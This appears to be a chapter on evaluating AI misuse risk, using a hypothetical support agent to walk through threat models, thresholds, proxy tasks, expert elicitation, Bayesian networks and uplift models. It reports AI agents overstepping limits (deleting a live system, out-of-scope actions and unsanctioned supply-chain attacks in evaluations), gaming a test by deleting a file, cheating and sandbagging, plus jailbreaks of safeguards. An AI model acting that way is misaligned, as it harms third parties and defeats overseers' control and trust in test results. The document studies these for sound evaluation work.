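Whether to test with the safeguards on depends on which risk the company wants to know about. Gekker and colleagues distinguish *absolute risk*, which comes directly from the system, from *marginal risk*, the increase over what people could already do with other technology. *Residual risk* is what the system adds if nobody bypasses its safeguards. None of these quite fits the support agent, because the company plans to release it with an identity check that asks for a date of birth and a postcode, and attackers will try to get past that check. The evaluator therefore leaves the check on and lets the testers try to persuade the agent to skip it.

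The next entry is the capability that the harm requires. Since most harms require several, Gekker and colleagues advise testing the ones whose absence holds attackers back, that are the hardest part of the work, or that would let an attack grow in scale. For insiders, the capability to test was moving between machines in the network. The support agent needs much less skill to cause harm. Its search tool reaches every record, so it only has to find another customer's record and repeat it. If the company restricted the tool to the logged-in customer's record, persuading the agent would no longer be enough, and the evaluator would have to test the tool's code instead.

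Finally, the evaluator sets the threshold for action. In the cyber example, the system crosses the threshold if the code it writes spreads through the network and causes damage 10% of the time. Testers can run that code against the security products that the state requires infrastructure operators to use. The list of products required today is a fact, next year's list is a belief, and the 10% is a working assumption that the decision-maker could replace. Gekker and colleagues say a threshold should be convenient to measure, correspond closely to the threat, and leave experts in little doubt about whether a system has crossed it. They want people to argue about the threshold before the test, because a dispute is more damaging once the results are known.

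They also recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds. The company's rule about leaks is a risk threshold, so the evaluator has to convert it into a success rate that she can measure. If *h* is the hostile share and α the success rate of an attempt, the rule requires

100,000 × *h* × α < 2.

In the high-attack scenario *h* is 1%, so α has to be below 0.2%. In the low-attack scenario α only has to be below 20%. She averages the two scenarios using her prior, which gives an *h* of 0.109% and a limit of about 1.8%. An agent that gives way to 1% of attempts would pass under this limit but fail under the high-attack one. The threshold therefore depends on her belief about customers and on her decision to average the scenarios.

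### The completed sheet

| Entry | What the evaluator writes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Release to the public if the company expects fewer than two leaks in the first 100,000 requests | Choice, made by the company |
| Harm | A reply gives or confirms any detail from another customer's record | Choice |
| Detection | A program searches replies for invented details, and a person reads a sample | Choice, with an error rate she can estimate |
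| Attackers | Customers who want a particular person's address or phone number | Belief |
| Hostile share of requests | 0.01% (probability 0.9) or 1% (probability 0.1) | Belief |
| Other users | Ordinary requests never cause a leak | Belief |
| Access | A customer account and the chat window | Fact about the planned release |
| Knowledge | The victim's name and email address, but not the agent's instructions | Belief |
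| Budget | Each message counts as one attempt, and testers may adapt | Choice |
| Safeguards | The identity check is on | Fact about the planned release, and a choice to test it that way |
| Capability needed | Find another customer's record and repeat it, with a tool that reaches all records | Fact |
| Test size | 10,000 attempts on the version the company plans to release | Choice |
| Threshold | Fewer than 1.8% of attempts succeed | Choice that depends on the hostile share |

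Even the facts go out of date, and the evaluator would have to revise the sheet if the company added a tool or changed the model.

### A threat that nobody listed

The entry about other users is the most likely to cause trouble. Suppose the agent sometimes confuses two customers who have the same name. If this happens once in 50,000 ordinary requests, the company should expect about two leaks in the first 100,000, which is enough to break its rule without an attacker. The evaluator's 10,000 hostile messages are very unlikely to reveal the problem, because she designed them to test something else.

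In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call the assumption behind this mistake "comprehensive threat modelling". Anyone who concludes that a system is safe because it showed no dangerous abilities in testing assumes that the evaluators considered every relevant route to harm. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify this assumption for human misuse, provided that evaluators can find every route an attacker could find. That is hard when the attacker might be a state. They are more pessimistic about AI systems that cause harm on their own initiative, since a system may find routes that no human has thought of.

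A threat model that lists only malicious users would miss harm that occurs without an attacker. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was assigned a routine bug fix. The agent decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it, and the service was down for 13 hours.

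Evaluators can also overlook a threat from the test itself. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in a cyber evaluation had acted against real people and organisations. The agents' task was to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of them. Counting retrieved flags would not have revealed these actions, which AISI identified by reviewing the transcripts after an alert. OpenAI, whose model GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, reports that the agents had live internet access but no explicit instructions about how they could use it. AISI considers this a possible contributing cause.

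### A task that does not stand for the real one

Evaluators can't let a model attack a power station, so they use a *proxy task*, a safer task that stands in for the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model's failure at the proxy task is reassuring only if a model must be able to do the proxy task in order to do the real one. If there is another way to do the real task, a model can fail the proxy task and still be dangerous.

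AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, on a simulated attack on industrial control equipment, which the model could not complete. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so AISI learned little about its skill with industrial equipment. An attacker who already had access to that equipment would not need to get through the office part.

The opposite error is to credit a model with a skill it didn't use. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging test that scored a model on whether its output matched a certain file. The model deleted the file and output nothing, and it received a nearly perfect score.

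The support agent's test database is a proxy too. If it holds 50 invented customers with 50 different names, the agent can't confuse two people called Maria Garcia. Adding ordinary requests would not expose this problem unless the evaluator also gave some customers the same name.

A good proxy task can still mislead if the testers don't get the best out of the model. Barnett and Thiergart call the relevant assumption adequate *elicitation*. Their follow-up, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), describes a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Another team then gave the same model better *scaffolding*, the software around a model that supplies tools and feeds results back to it. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.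 Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations establish lower bounds on what a model can do, but not upper bounds.

When testing for misuse, evaluators need to do better than the attackers, but they don't need to find the model's absolute limit. The developer can help by giving evaluators advantages that the public lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training. The support agent's evaluator could let her testers read the agent's instructions. If they succeed 1% of the time with that help, real customers who are no more skilled will probably do no better.

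### Work on these assumptions since 2024

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and to halt development if the justifications are inadequate. They list seven more assumptions for decisions that also cover future models. Two of these are that warning signs will appear before the dangerous capability does, and that the gap will be long enough for someone to act. They see no way to justify either at present.

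Researchers have made the most visible progress on elicitation. AISI published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025, and in December 2025 it reported on ten methods for detecting *sandbagging*, when a model deliberately underperforms. In 2026 it showed that agents solve harder tasks when evaluators raise the cap on computing power, so the cap also belongs on the sheet. These methods make a low score more informative, but it is still only a lower bound on the model's capability.

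Proxy tasks have become more realistic. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test suite that uses current commercial software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no predefined way in. GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, solved 63% of the easy challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%. Astra also scored 100% on an existing benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the material had been in the model's training data and built a new benchmark from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Proxy tasks still differ from real attacks in some ways. AISI acknowledged in 2026 that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. In July 2026 it also reported cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability.

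Much less evidence supports the assumption that evaluators have thought of every threat. AISI can test new models for misbehaviour that has already occurred in an incident, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. But it described how to spot failures with no precedent as an urgent and open technical question.

In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. Developers can choose to use it to state their assumptions, whereas Barnett and Thiergart propose a legal duty.

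### Conditions are part of the number

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the institute's tests of the model before its public release. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. Nobody had asked the model to carry one out, and the targets were outside the scope of its task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried out such an attack in full in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, never did.

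It would be a mistake to read 29.2% as Astra's rate of attacking people. It estimates a conditional probability:

Pr(completed attack | simulated cyber evaluation, classifiers off, these instructions, these replies).

AISI chose each item after the bar. Other language models simulated the entire environment, so no real system was at risk. AISI switched off the classifiers, which are filters designed to block this kind of activity, to see what the model would attempt without them. Switching them off suits a question about the model's own tendencies. A company that wants to know how often an attack would succeed with the filters on needs a different test, because the 29.2% figure doesn't measure how many of those attacks the filters would have stopped.

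The instructions were also a test condition. Even after AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra occasionally completed attacks. Another condition was the reply to requests for permission. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The two older models never asked, so the reply could affect only Astra, and some of the gap between 29.2% and 6.3% may depend on how AISI worded it. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently.

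Conditions can also differ from what the evaluators think they have set. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. The prediction proved wrong within the year, when GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished.

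AISI chose to disable the models' safeguards and to have nobody respond to the attack, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains, but it did not choose where the models started. A misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI describing this as a position of "assumed compromise". AISI plans to test one starting point outside the network and one inside. The 23 successes so far are evidence about an attacker who already has a foothold in the network, and they don't show how often the same models would get in from outside.

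## Choosing between a probability, a range and the worst case

The evaluator's sheet for the support agent gives the hostile share of requests as 0.01% with probability 0.9 or 1% with probability 0.1. She could have written that line in three other ways, and the choice can change whether the company releases the agent. The company's rule is to release if it expects fewer than two leaks in the first 100,000 requests.

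### Four ways to write one line

Here *q* is a deployment distribution, and *R*(*q*) is the quantity the company wants to know about it, such as the expected number of leaks or the chance of at least one leak.

The shortest version is a single best-guess distribution, *q*\*, which gives the answer

*R*(*q*\*).

Reporting a best guess takes only one judgement, but "best guess" can mean either the most likely value or the average weighted by probability. Here the most likely hostile share is 0.01%, which implies 0.1 expected leaks, while the weighted average of the two possible shares is 0.109%, which implies 1.09. An evaluator who reports a best guess has to say which she means.

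The sheet as it stands uses scenarios with probabilities. If scenario *i* has the distribution *q*ᵢ and the probability *p*ᵢ, the answer is

*p*₁*R*(*q*₁) + *p*₂*R*(*q*₂) + …

For this she needs a list of scenarios that covers everything she thinks possible, and a probability for each.

Suppose she can list what might happen but has no basis for saying how likely it is. She can then name a set of distributions, *Q*, and report a range:

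from min *R*(*q*) to max *R*(*q*), over every *q* in *Q*.

This requires only the edges of the set. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) defines a *credal set* as a closed, convex set of probability distributions. A closed set includes its own boundary, and a convex set includes every mixture of any two members. Adding the mixtures doesn't widen the range of expected leaks, because an average lies between the smallest and largest numbers that go into it. For AI risks with no historical record, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends placing likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of looking for exact probabilities.

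The last version reports only the worst case within stated limits, *B*:

max *R*(*q*), over every *q* that *B* allows.

The worst case is calculated the same way as the top of a range, but its limits can describe what is possible rather than what she finds plausible. Without limits, all 100,000 requests could be hostile, and the worst case would be 1,000 expected leaks. If the company will switch the agent off after 1,000 attempts, the worst case falls to 10.

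| Form | What the evaluator writes | Expected leaks in 100,000 requests | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess (average) | Hostile share of 0.109% | 1.09 | 66% |
| Scenarios with probabilities | 0.01% (probability 0.9) or 1% (probability 0.1) | 1.09 | 19% |
| Set of distributions | Anything from 0.01% to 1% | 0.1 to 10 | 9.5% to over 99.9% |
| Worst case within limits | At most 1% | 10 | Over 99.9% |

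Under its rule, the company would release the agent based on either of the first two rows and hold it back based on the last. The range doesn't determine whether to release it, because the range includes numbers above and below two.

### Why 66% becomes 19%

The first two rows agree about the expected number of leaks and disagree sharply about the chance of having any. To get 66%, the evaluator treats the average harm rate, 1.09 in 100,000, as if it were the known rate for every request:

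1 − (1 − 0.0000109)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 66%.

To get 19%, she works out the chance within each scenario and averages afterwards. The low-attack scenario has a 9.5% chance of at least one leak, and the high-attack scenario is almost certain to produce one:

0.9 × 9.5% + 0.1 × 99.995% ≈ 19%.

Given the evaluator's beliefs, 19% is the right answer, because all 100,000 requests come from the same population of customers. If she is wrong about that population, she is wrong about every request. The 66% would be correct if each request had its own independent chance of coming from a low-attack or a high-attack world.

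The general result behind this is *Jensen's inequality*. If the graph of a function *f* bends downwards, the average of *f* is never more than *f* of the average:

E[*f*(*r*)] ≤ *f*(E[*r*]).

Here *r* is the harm rate and *f*(*r*) = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ is the chance of at least one leak in *n* requests. The graph of *f* curves because leaks after the first don't count. Increasing the harm rate from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 raises the chance from 9.5% to 63%, but another tenfold increase can add at most 37 points. The expected number of leaks, *nr*, is a straight line, so it is 1.09 whether the evaluator averages the harm rates before calculating it or averages the results afterward.

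The 66% figure errs on the side of caution for a single leak, but the same method badly underestimates the chance of several. Treating the rate as a known 1.09 in 100,000 gives about a 0.5% chance of five or more leaks. Keeping the scenarios separate gives 9.7%, because the high-attack scenario brings ten leaks on average. A company that used the first calculation to insure itself against a cluster of leaks would underestimate the risk almost twentyfold.

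### Asking experts for probabilities

The evaluator still needs a source for her 0.9 and 0.1. When there are no records to count, risk analysts usually ask experts, in a procedure they call *elicitation*. (The word also refers to getting the best performance out of a model, which is a separate matter.)

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a protocol called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert makes a private estimate, the group discusses the differences, and each expert estimates again. To reduce overconfidence, the protocol breaks each question into four steps. An expert estimating the hostile share would give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and then her confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values.

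Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, ran a study of this kind with nine cybersecurity experts. Their model of a cyberattack multiplies four factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given benchmark task. They disagreed far more about the numbers of attackers and attempts and the amount of damage than about the chance of success. That isn't surprising, since a probability can't go above 1 and the number of attackers has no such limit. But it is a problem for the support agent's evaluator, who can measure the chance of success herself and needs help with the kinds of quantities experts disagree about most. Disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks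 got harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable systems.

Experts also have biases. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that an expert may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure and overestimate the chance of another. The work is also tedious, since a model with 20 parameters and five levels of AI capability requires 100 estimates from each expert in each round. Murray and colleagues therefore tried using language models to simulate the experts. The simulated estimates were close to the human ones for probabilities, but were often much lower for increases in quantities such as the number of attackers. The simulated ranges were also narrower, but this is not evidence that the estimates were better informed.

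The evaluator then has to combine the experts' answers. Suppose three experts put the probability of the high-attack scenario at 5%, 10% and 45%. The mean is 20%, which implies 2.08 expected leaks, above the threshold for release. The median is 10%, which implies 1.09, below the threshold. One principled way to combine the estimates is Roger Cooke's method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. In another, called SHELF, the group tries to agree on what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The evaluator should choose the method before she sees the estimates, for the same reason that she settles the threshold before the test.

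She should also combine the experts' conclusions, not their inputs. If one expert expects 10 attackers with a 50% chance of success each, and another expects 100 attackers with a 5% chance, both predict five successful attacks. Averaging the inputs first would give 55 attackers with a 27.5% chance, or about 15 successes, which neither expert believes. Murray and colleagues avoid this by running a separate *Monte Carlo simulation* for each expert, drawing thousands of random values from that expert's ranges and multiplying them together. They then pool the results, in effect treating each expert as a scenario.

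They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and publish them so that experts can see precisely where they disagree. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes an earlier workshop in which experts turned scores on the cyber benchmark Cybench into probabilities. It also calls its results preliminary and indicative.

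### Bayesian networks for cyber risk

A bare figure of 10% for the high-attack scenario is hard to critique in detail. A *Bayesian network* breaks the figure into parts. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain variable and each arrow shows that one variable affects the probabilities of another.

In a small network for the support agent, the first node might be whether fraudsters start discussing the agent on an online forum, and an arrow would lead from it to the attack scenario. The evaluator gives the discussion a probability of 20%. If it happens, she puts the high-attack scenario at 40%, and if not, at 2.5%. Her overall probability is

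0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%.

This is the figure she started with, but she can now say what would change it. If the discussion appears, the probability rises to 40% and the expected number of leaks to about 4.1, so the company would break its rule by releasing the agent. She can also infer that, if the high-attack scenario occurs, there is an 80% chance that fraudsters were discussing the agent.

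*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that AI developers and regulators use such networks to define the point at which cyber risk becomes intolerable. Where data are missing, experts would supply probabilities, each with a weight that works like a sample size. An estimate of 10% with a weight of 20 counts the same as 20 past cases of which two were positive, so real data can gradually outweigh it as they come in.

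Their case study is phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages to get passwords or money. In one experiment they cite, people clicked on 54% of messages from an automated AI system, about the same as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same experiment, a language model used as a filter caught 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. If every inbox used that filter, and the messages that got past it were no more persuasive than the rest, people would click on only about 1.5% of the AI system's messages. A network includes both the click rate and the filter's catch rate, whereas a test of the AI system's persuasiveness would give only the click rate.

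The published phishing network is only an illustration and does not estimate actual risk. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles. Simple networks often reduce each step of an attack to success or failure, which leaves out partial successes. Security companies may exaggerate threats in their reports to sell products. Someone has to revise both the network's structure and its numbers as attacks change. There is also no set of past AI catastrophes to check the results against.

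Bayesian networks can also require too many estimates. A node with ten yes-or-no influences needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations, and no expert can give a considered answer to all of them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the limits of Bayesian networks, along with the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts at all. The report, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, finds no consensus on the best way to model AI risk, even though the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods.

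### The uplift model

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for a narrower question. If a developer's AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm, how much risk remains once safeguards make it hard to misuse? The extra risk that an AI system creates is called its *uplift*.

The model rests on the idea that safeguards cost attackers time. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year, *a*, the damage from each success, *D*, and how long attackers are willing to keep trying, which is a distribution *f*(*t*) over the time *t*. They also estimate *p*(*t*), the chance that an attempt succeeds after that much time. The expected annual damage is

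*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

and the uplift is the difference between this figure with the safeguarded assistant and without any assistant:

*U* = *R*(with safeguards) − *R*(no assistant).

(The paper's formula for the second term prints the success curve for an assistant without safeguards, apparently by mistake, since its own definitions call for the curve with no assistant.)

The success curve for the safeguarded assistant comes partly from a test. A *red team*, a group of people whom the developer pays to play the attackers, tries to get the assistant to answer a list of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes. If an attacker would make *r* requests at a rate of *Q* per day, and getting past the safeguards takes an extra *E*(*r*) days, then

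*p*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) with safeguards = *p*(*r*/*Q*) without safeguards.

In other words, the attacker can reach the same chance of success but has to work longer for it.

Suppose a hypothetical attacker can complete 2.5 requests per day without safeguards, and that getting past the safeguards adds 0.6 days to each request. The attacker then completes 100 requests in 100 days, which would have taken 40 days without safeguards. So the attacker's chance of success after 100 days with safeguards is the same as after 40 days without them.

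| Time the attacker spends | Share of attackers | Success, no assistant | Success, no safeguards | Success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days | 80% | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| 100 days | 20% | 3% | 25% | 10% |
| Average | | 1.4% | 13% | 5.2% |

With ten attempts per year, the expected number of successes is 0.14 without the assistant, 1.3 with an unprotected assistant and 0.52 with a protected one. The uplift of the protected assistant is therefore 0.38 expected successes per year. The developer multiplies this uplift by *D* and compares the result with its limit.

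Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and say that some are false but that developers can make all of them conservative. The most doubtful assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed, because an assistant that makes an attack easier may also tempt more people to try. If it doubled the attempts to 20, the expected number of successes would be 1.04 and the uplift 0.90, more than twice the original figure. In Murray and colleagues' model, AI can change the number of attackers, and they found that all four of their factors contributed to the increase in risk across their scenarios.

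The paper also uses a worst case when a probability would be hard to defend. Nobody knows when someone will find a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that defeats the safeguards for every request. Clymer and colleagues therefore simulate a deployment in which someone finds one and the safeguards stop working. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, because novices need time to carry out an attack. A developer that can fix the problem or restrict access within one month would be fast enough, however likely the jailbreak was.

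### Does the evaluator need exact probabilities?

Savage's theorem implies that a person with consistent preferences chooses as if she had one exact set of probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that many sensible people make but that no single set of probabilities can explain. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. One ball is drawn, and a correct bet on its colour wins £100. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

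The first choice implies that black has a probability below 1/3. In the second choice, "black or yellow" has a probability of exactly 2/3, so someone who prefers it must put "red or yellow" below 2/3. That means yellow is below 1/3 and black is above it, which contradicts the first choice.

Savage's defenders regard this as a mistake that people should correct once someone points it out. Others regard it as a reasonable response to knowing less about some bets than about others. The statistician Peter Walley developed the second view into a full theory in 1991. The Dutch book argument assumes that the evaluator has one price at which she would either buy or sell a bet. As *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* explains, theories like Walley's give her two prices, the highest at which she would buy and the lowest at which she would sell. She might pay up to 5 pence for a bet that pays £1 in the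 high-attack scenario, sell it only for 15 pence or more, and refuse to trade in between. No combination of bets at her prices can guarantee her a loss as long as at least one ordinary set of probabilities fits all those prices.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had supplied a matching rule for decisions in 1989. The decision-maker works out the lowest expected benefit of each option across the set of distributions, and chooses the option for which this figure is highest:

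choose *x* to maximise min E[benefit of *x*], over every distribution in the set.

This explains Ellsberg's urn. The probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, while the probability of red is always 1/3. The probability of "red or yellow" could be as low as 1/3, while the probability of "black or yellow" is always 2/3.

Supporters of exact probabilities can reasonably reply that an evaluator who can't decide between 5%, 10% and 15% for the high-attack scenario can give each figure equal weight, which makes her probability 10%. For a single release, she can average any uncertainty about a probability into one figure in this way. If choosing 10% is arbitrary, so is choosing 5% and 15% as the two ends of a range.

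A range also may not yield a decision. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) points out that one option is clearly better than another only if it is better under every distribution in the set. A public release might be better than a restricted one if the high-attack scenario has a probability of 5% but worse if the probability is 30%, so someone whose range includes both can't rank them. The person making the decision then has to add a rule, such as averaging the distributions or preparing for the worst. The same problem makes it harder to reward honest reporting. A squared penalty rewards an evaluator for reporting a single probability truthfully, but several impossibility theorems rule out an equivalent for sets of distributions when she knows nothing about how the company will use her answer. The same paper shows that a penalty can work if the company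 tells her the probability that it will use each rule and then picks one at random with those probabilities.

For the support agent, an evaluator can sometimes make the decision without settling this dispute. The company's rule allows the release if the high-attack scenario has a probability below about 19%. If her range is 5% to 15%, she expects between 0.6 and 1.6 leaks and can approve the release without choosing an exact probability. If her range is 5% to 30%, she expects between 0.6 and 3.1 leaks, and the rule doesn't settle the decision because the range crosses the threshold. Reporting only a probability of 10% would hide how a modest increase in her estimate could reverse the decision, so the range is worth reporting even if the company requires a single number in the end.

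### Worst cases and false alarms

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that safety research should put limits on the worst outcomes instead of reporting average performance, because some risks are *fat-tailed*, meaning that rare events account for much of the total harm. A system with such risks can have an excellent average record and still be dangerous.

In a third scenario for the support agent, attackers find a way to extract the records of all 50,000 customers. If the evaluator gives this a probability of 1 in 10,000, it adds five expected leaks, more than everything else on the sheet combined, and the company can't release the agent. If she gives it 1 in 100,000, it adds half an expected leak and the release goes ahead. Averaging is still mathematically correct, but no panel of experts can reliably tell those two probabilities apart, so the decision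 depends almost entirely on a number that nobody knows.

Worst cases are too easy to produce. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and placing needless burdens on AI companies. Cautious assumptions also compound when factors are multiplied. If an analyst doubles each of the four factors in Murray and colleagues' model to be safe, the estimated damage becomes 16 times as large, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell how much of it comes from caution. After several inflated estimates, a company may start to ignore them.

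In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a compromise between averaging predictions and assuming the worst case. They consider a set of theories about the world, one of which is correct. Averaging the theories' predictions can miss a danger that only the correct theory predicts. Using the highest predicted chance of harm can't underestimate the danger, but it gives a far-fetched theory as much influence as a likely one. In one version of their proposal, they multiply each theory's probability by the chance of harm it predicts, then use the prediction of the theory with the highest product.

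For the chance of at least one leak, the low-attack scenario scores 0.9 × 9.5%, or 8.6%, and the high-attack scenario scores 0.1 × 99.995%, or 10%, so the company would plan for a leak. But if the probability of the high-attack scenario were 8% instead of 10%, the low-attack scenario would score higher and the estimate would drop from over 99.9% to 9.5%. This sudden jump makes the rule hard to apply when the prior is a rough guess. Bengio and colleagues prove that their estimate is eventually at least as high as the true risk if the correct theory is among the candidates and there are enough data. Before release there are no data from use, so the guarantee does not yet protect the evaluator.

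A better defence against false alarms is to justify the limits. "At most 1% of requests will be hostile" is hard to justify because it is a guess, and a critic can always propose 2%. A commitment that people can check, such as "The company will switch the agent off after 1,000 attempts", is easier to justify.

### Matching the form to the decision

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends six levels of analysis that the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell published in 1996. The first is to establish that a hazard exists. The next three are to identify the worst case, a plausible upper limit and a best estimate. The fifth is to produce a full probability distribution, and the sixth is to produce a family of distributions that shows how far experts disagree. Each level takes more work than the one before, and an evaluator has no reason to go further than the decision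 requires.

A best guess is enough when the company cares only about the total harm and the harms add up. If each leak costs £500 in compensation, the expected cost is £545 whether or not she separates the scenarios. Her best guess must be the average hostile share, because the most likely share would give £50.

A threat model needs scenarios with probabilities when the decision depends on how harms cluster. Such decisions include any promise that there will be no leaks and any plan for handling many leaks at once, such as hiring staff to contact the victims. Scenarios with probabilities are also best for a company that expects to learn from early use, because it can revise the probabilities as records arrive.

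A set of distributions is useful when several parties have to accept the decision, or when the evidence is too thin for probabilities that anyone would defend. The evaluator should first check whether the decision is the same across the whole set. If it is, the parties don't need to agree on a single distribution. If it isn't, she should investigate what the decision depends on, in this case whether the high-attack scenario is more or less likely than 19%. She shouldn't choose between averaging and the worst case on the company's behalf, because that choice depends on how much risk the company is willing to impose on its customers. How much evidence the company should demand also depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

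The worst case is appropriate when the harm would be irreversible, or when a precaution is a small burden compared with the harm. It is also useful for designing safeguards, because a company can often change the limits that determine it. Suppose the company switches the support agent off after 150 attempts instead of 1,000. At a success rate of 1%, it should expect at most 1.5 leaks, and it can release the agent under its own rule without knowing how many customers are hostile. This works only if the company can recognise an attempt. If it notices half of them, 300 will occur before it switches the agent off, and the worst case is three expected leaks.

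## Using records of real use to set and revise the threat model

The evaluator based her 0.9 and 0.1 on her own judgement or that of experts. Records of how people use AI systems can replace part of that judgement. Before release, those records have to come from other systems or from a small group of early users. After release, the support agent's own logs can show which of the two attack scenarios applies, or that neither does.

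### Logs of earlier models

A company that already runs a similar system can replay its traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes past conversations, replaces the original final reply in each with one written by the new model, and grades the new replies. The share that show a given kind of misbehaviour is a forecast of how often it will occur after release.

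*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports a study of GPT-5.4. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test built from challenging prompts.

These forecasts can fail because people ask the new model for different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To isolate the effect of changing requests, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from both GPT-5.2's deployment and GPT-5.4's own, and compared the rates. Changes in what people asked caused less error than flaws in the replay.

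That is encouraging for a company replacing one chatbot with its next version, since most users probably want the same things as before. The support agent is a harder case. If the company's old chatbot couldn't open account records, people would rarely have tried to get a stranger's address from it. The near absence of attempts in the old logs would therefore be weak evidence that the new agent will attract few.

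Logs also provide little evidence about rare events. If 0.01% of requests are hostile, 10,000 logged requests will contain one hostile request on average. OpenAI itself considers targeted tests better for severe but rare risks, because replayed traffic represents only risks above a certain prevalence.

An evaluator without access to private logs might use public ones. OpenAI tested this with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats that users agreed to share. It had five of its recent models write new final replies, graded the replies for 19 kinds of failure, and compared the results with recent private traffic. It gave two reasons to expect a difference: the ways people use AI have shifted in the past few years, and people may not share their more sensitive conversations. Users attempting misuse, such as trying to get another customer's address, have an especially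 strong reason not to share.

### Pilots, incidents and surveys

A limited release produces records of people using the actual product with its actual tools. If the company first offers the agent to 500 business clients under contract, the evaluator can see what they do with an assistant that can search account records. But these clients are identifiable and could lose their contracts, so finding no misuse among them is weak evidence about anonymous users. Attackers may also wait for the public release. The company could learn more by admitting a random sample of applicants instead of its most trusted clients.

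Incident reports show what attackers have done elsewhere. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) divide the study of malicious use into three stages: whether a system can do something harmful, how well it does it, and whether people use it that way in practice. They point out that analysts often guess wrong about the third. In the 1980s, American officials worried that if the source code for encryption became public, the Soviets would break into US networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities.

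For each case of observed misuse, Goldstein and Sastry ask what the system was used for, who used it and how often. Any of the answers can change a threat model. The support agent's evaluator assumed that attackers would be customers looking for a particular person's address. If reports about similar agents show that debt collectors make most of the attempts, she would need testers who know what a debt collector knows. If the reports show that fraudsters mainly want to find out whether stolen account details are still valid, she would need a definition of harm that covers confirming an account number.

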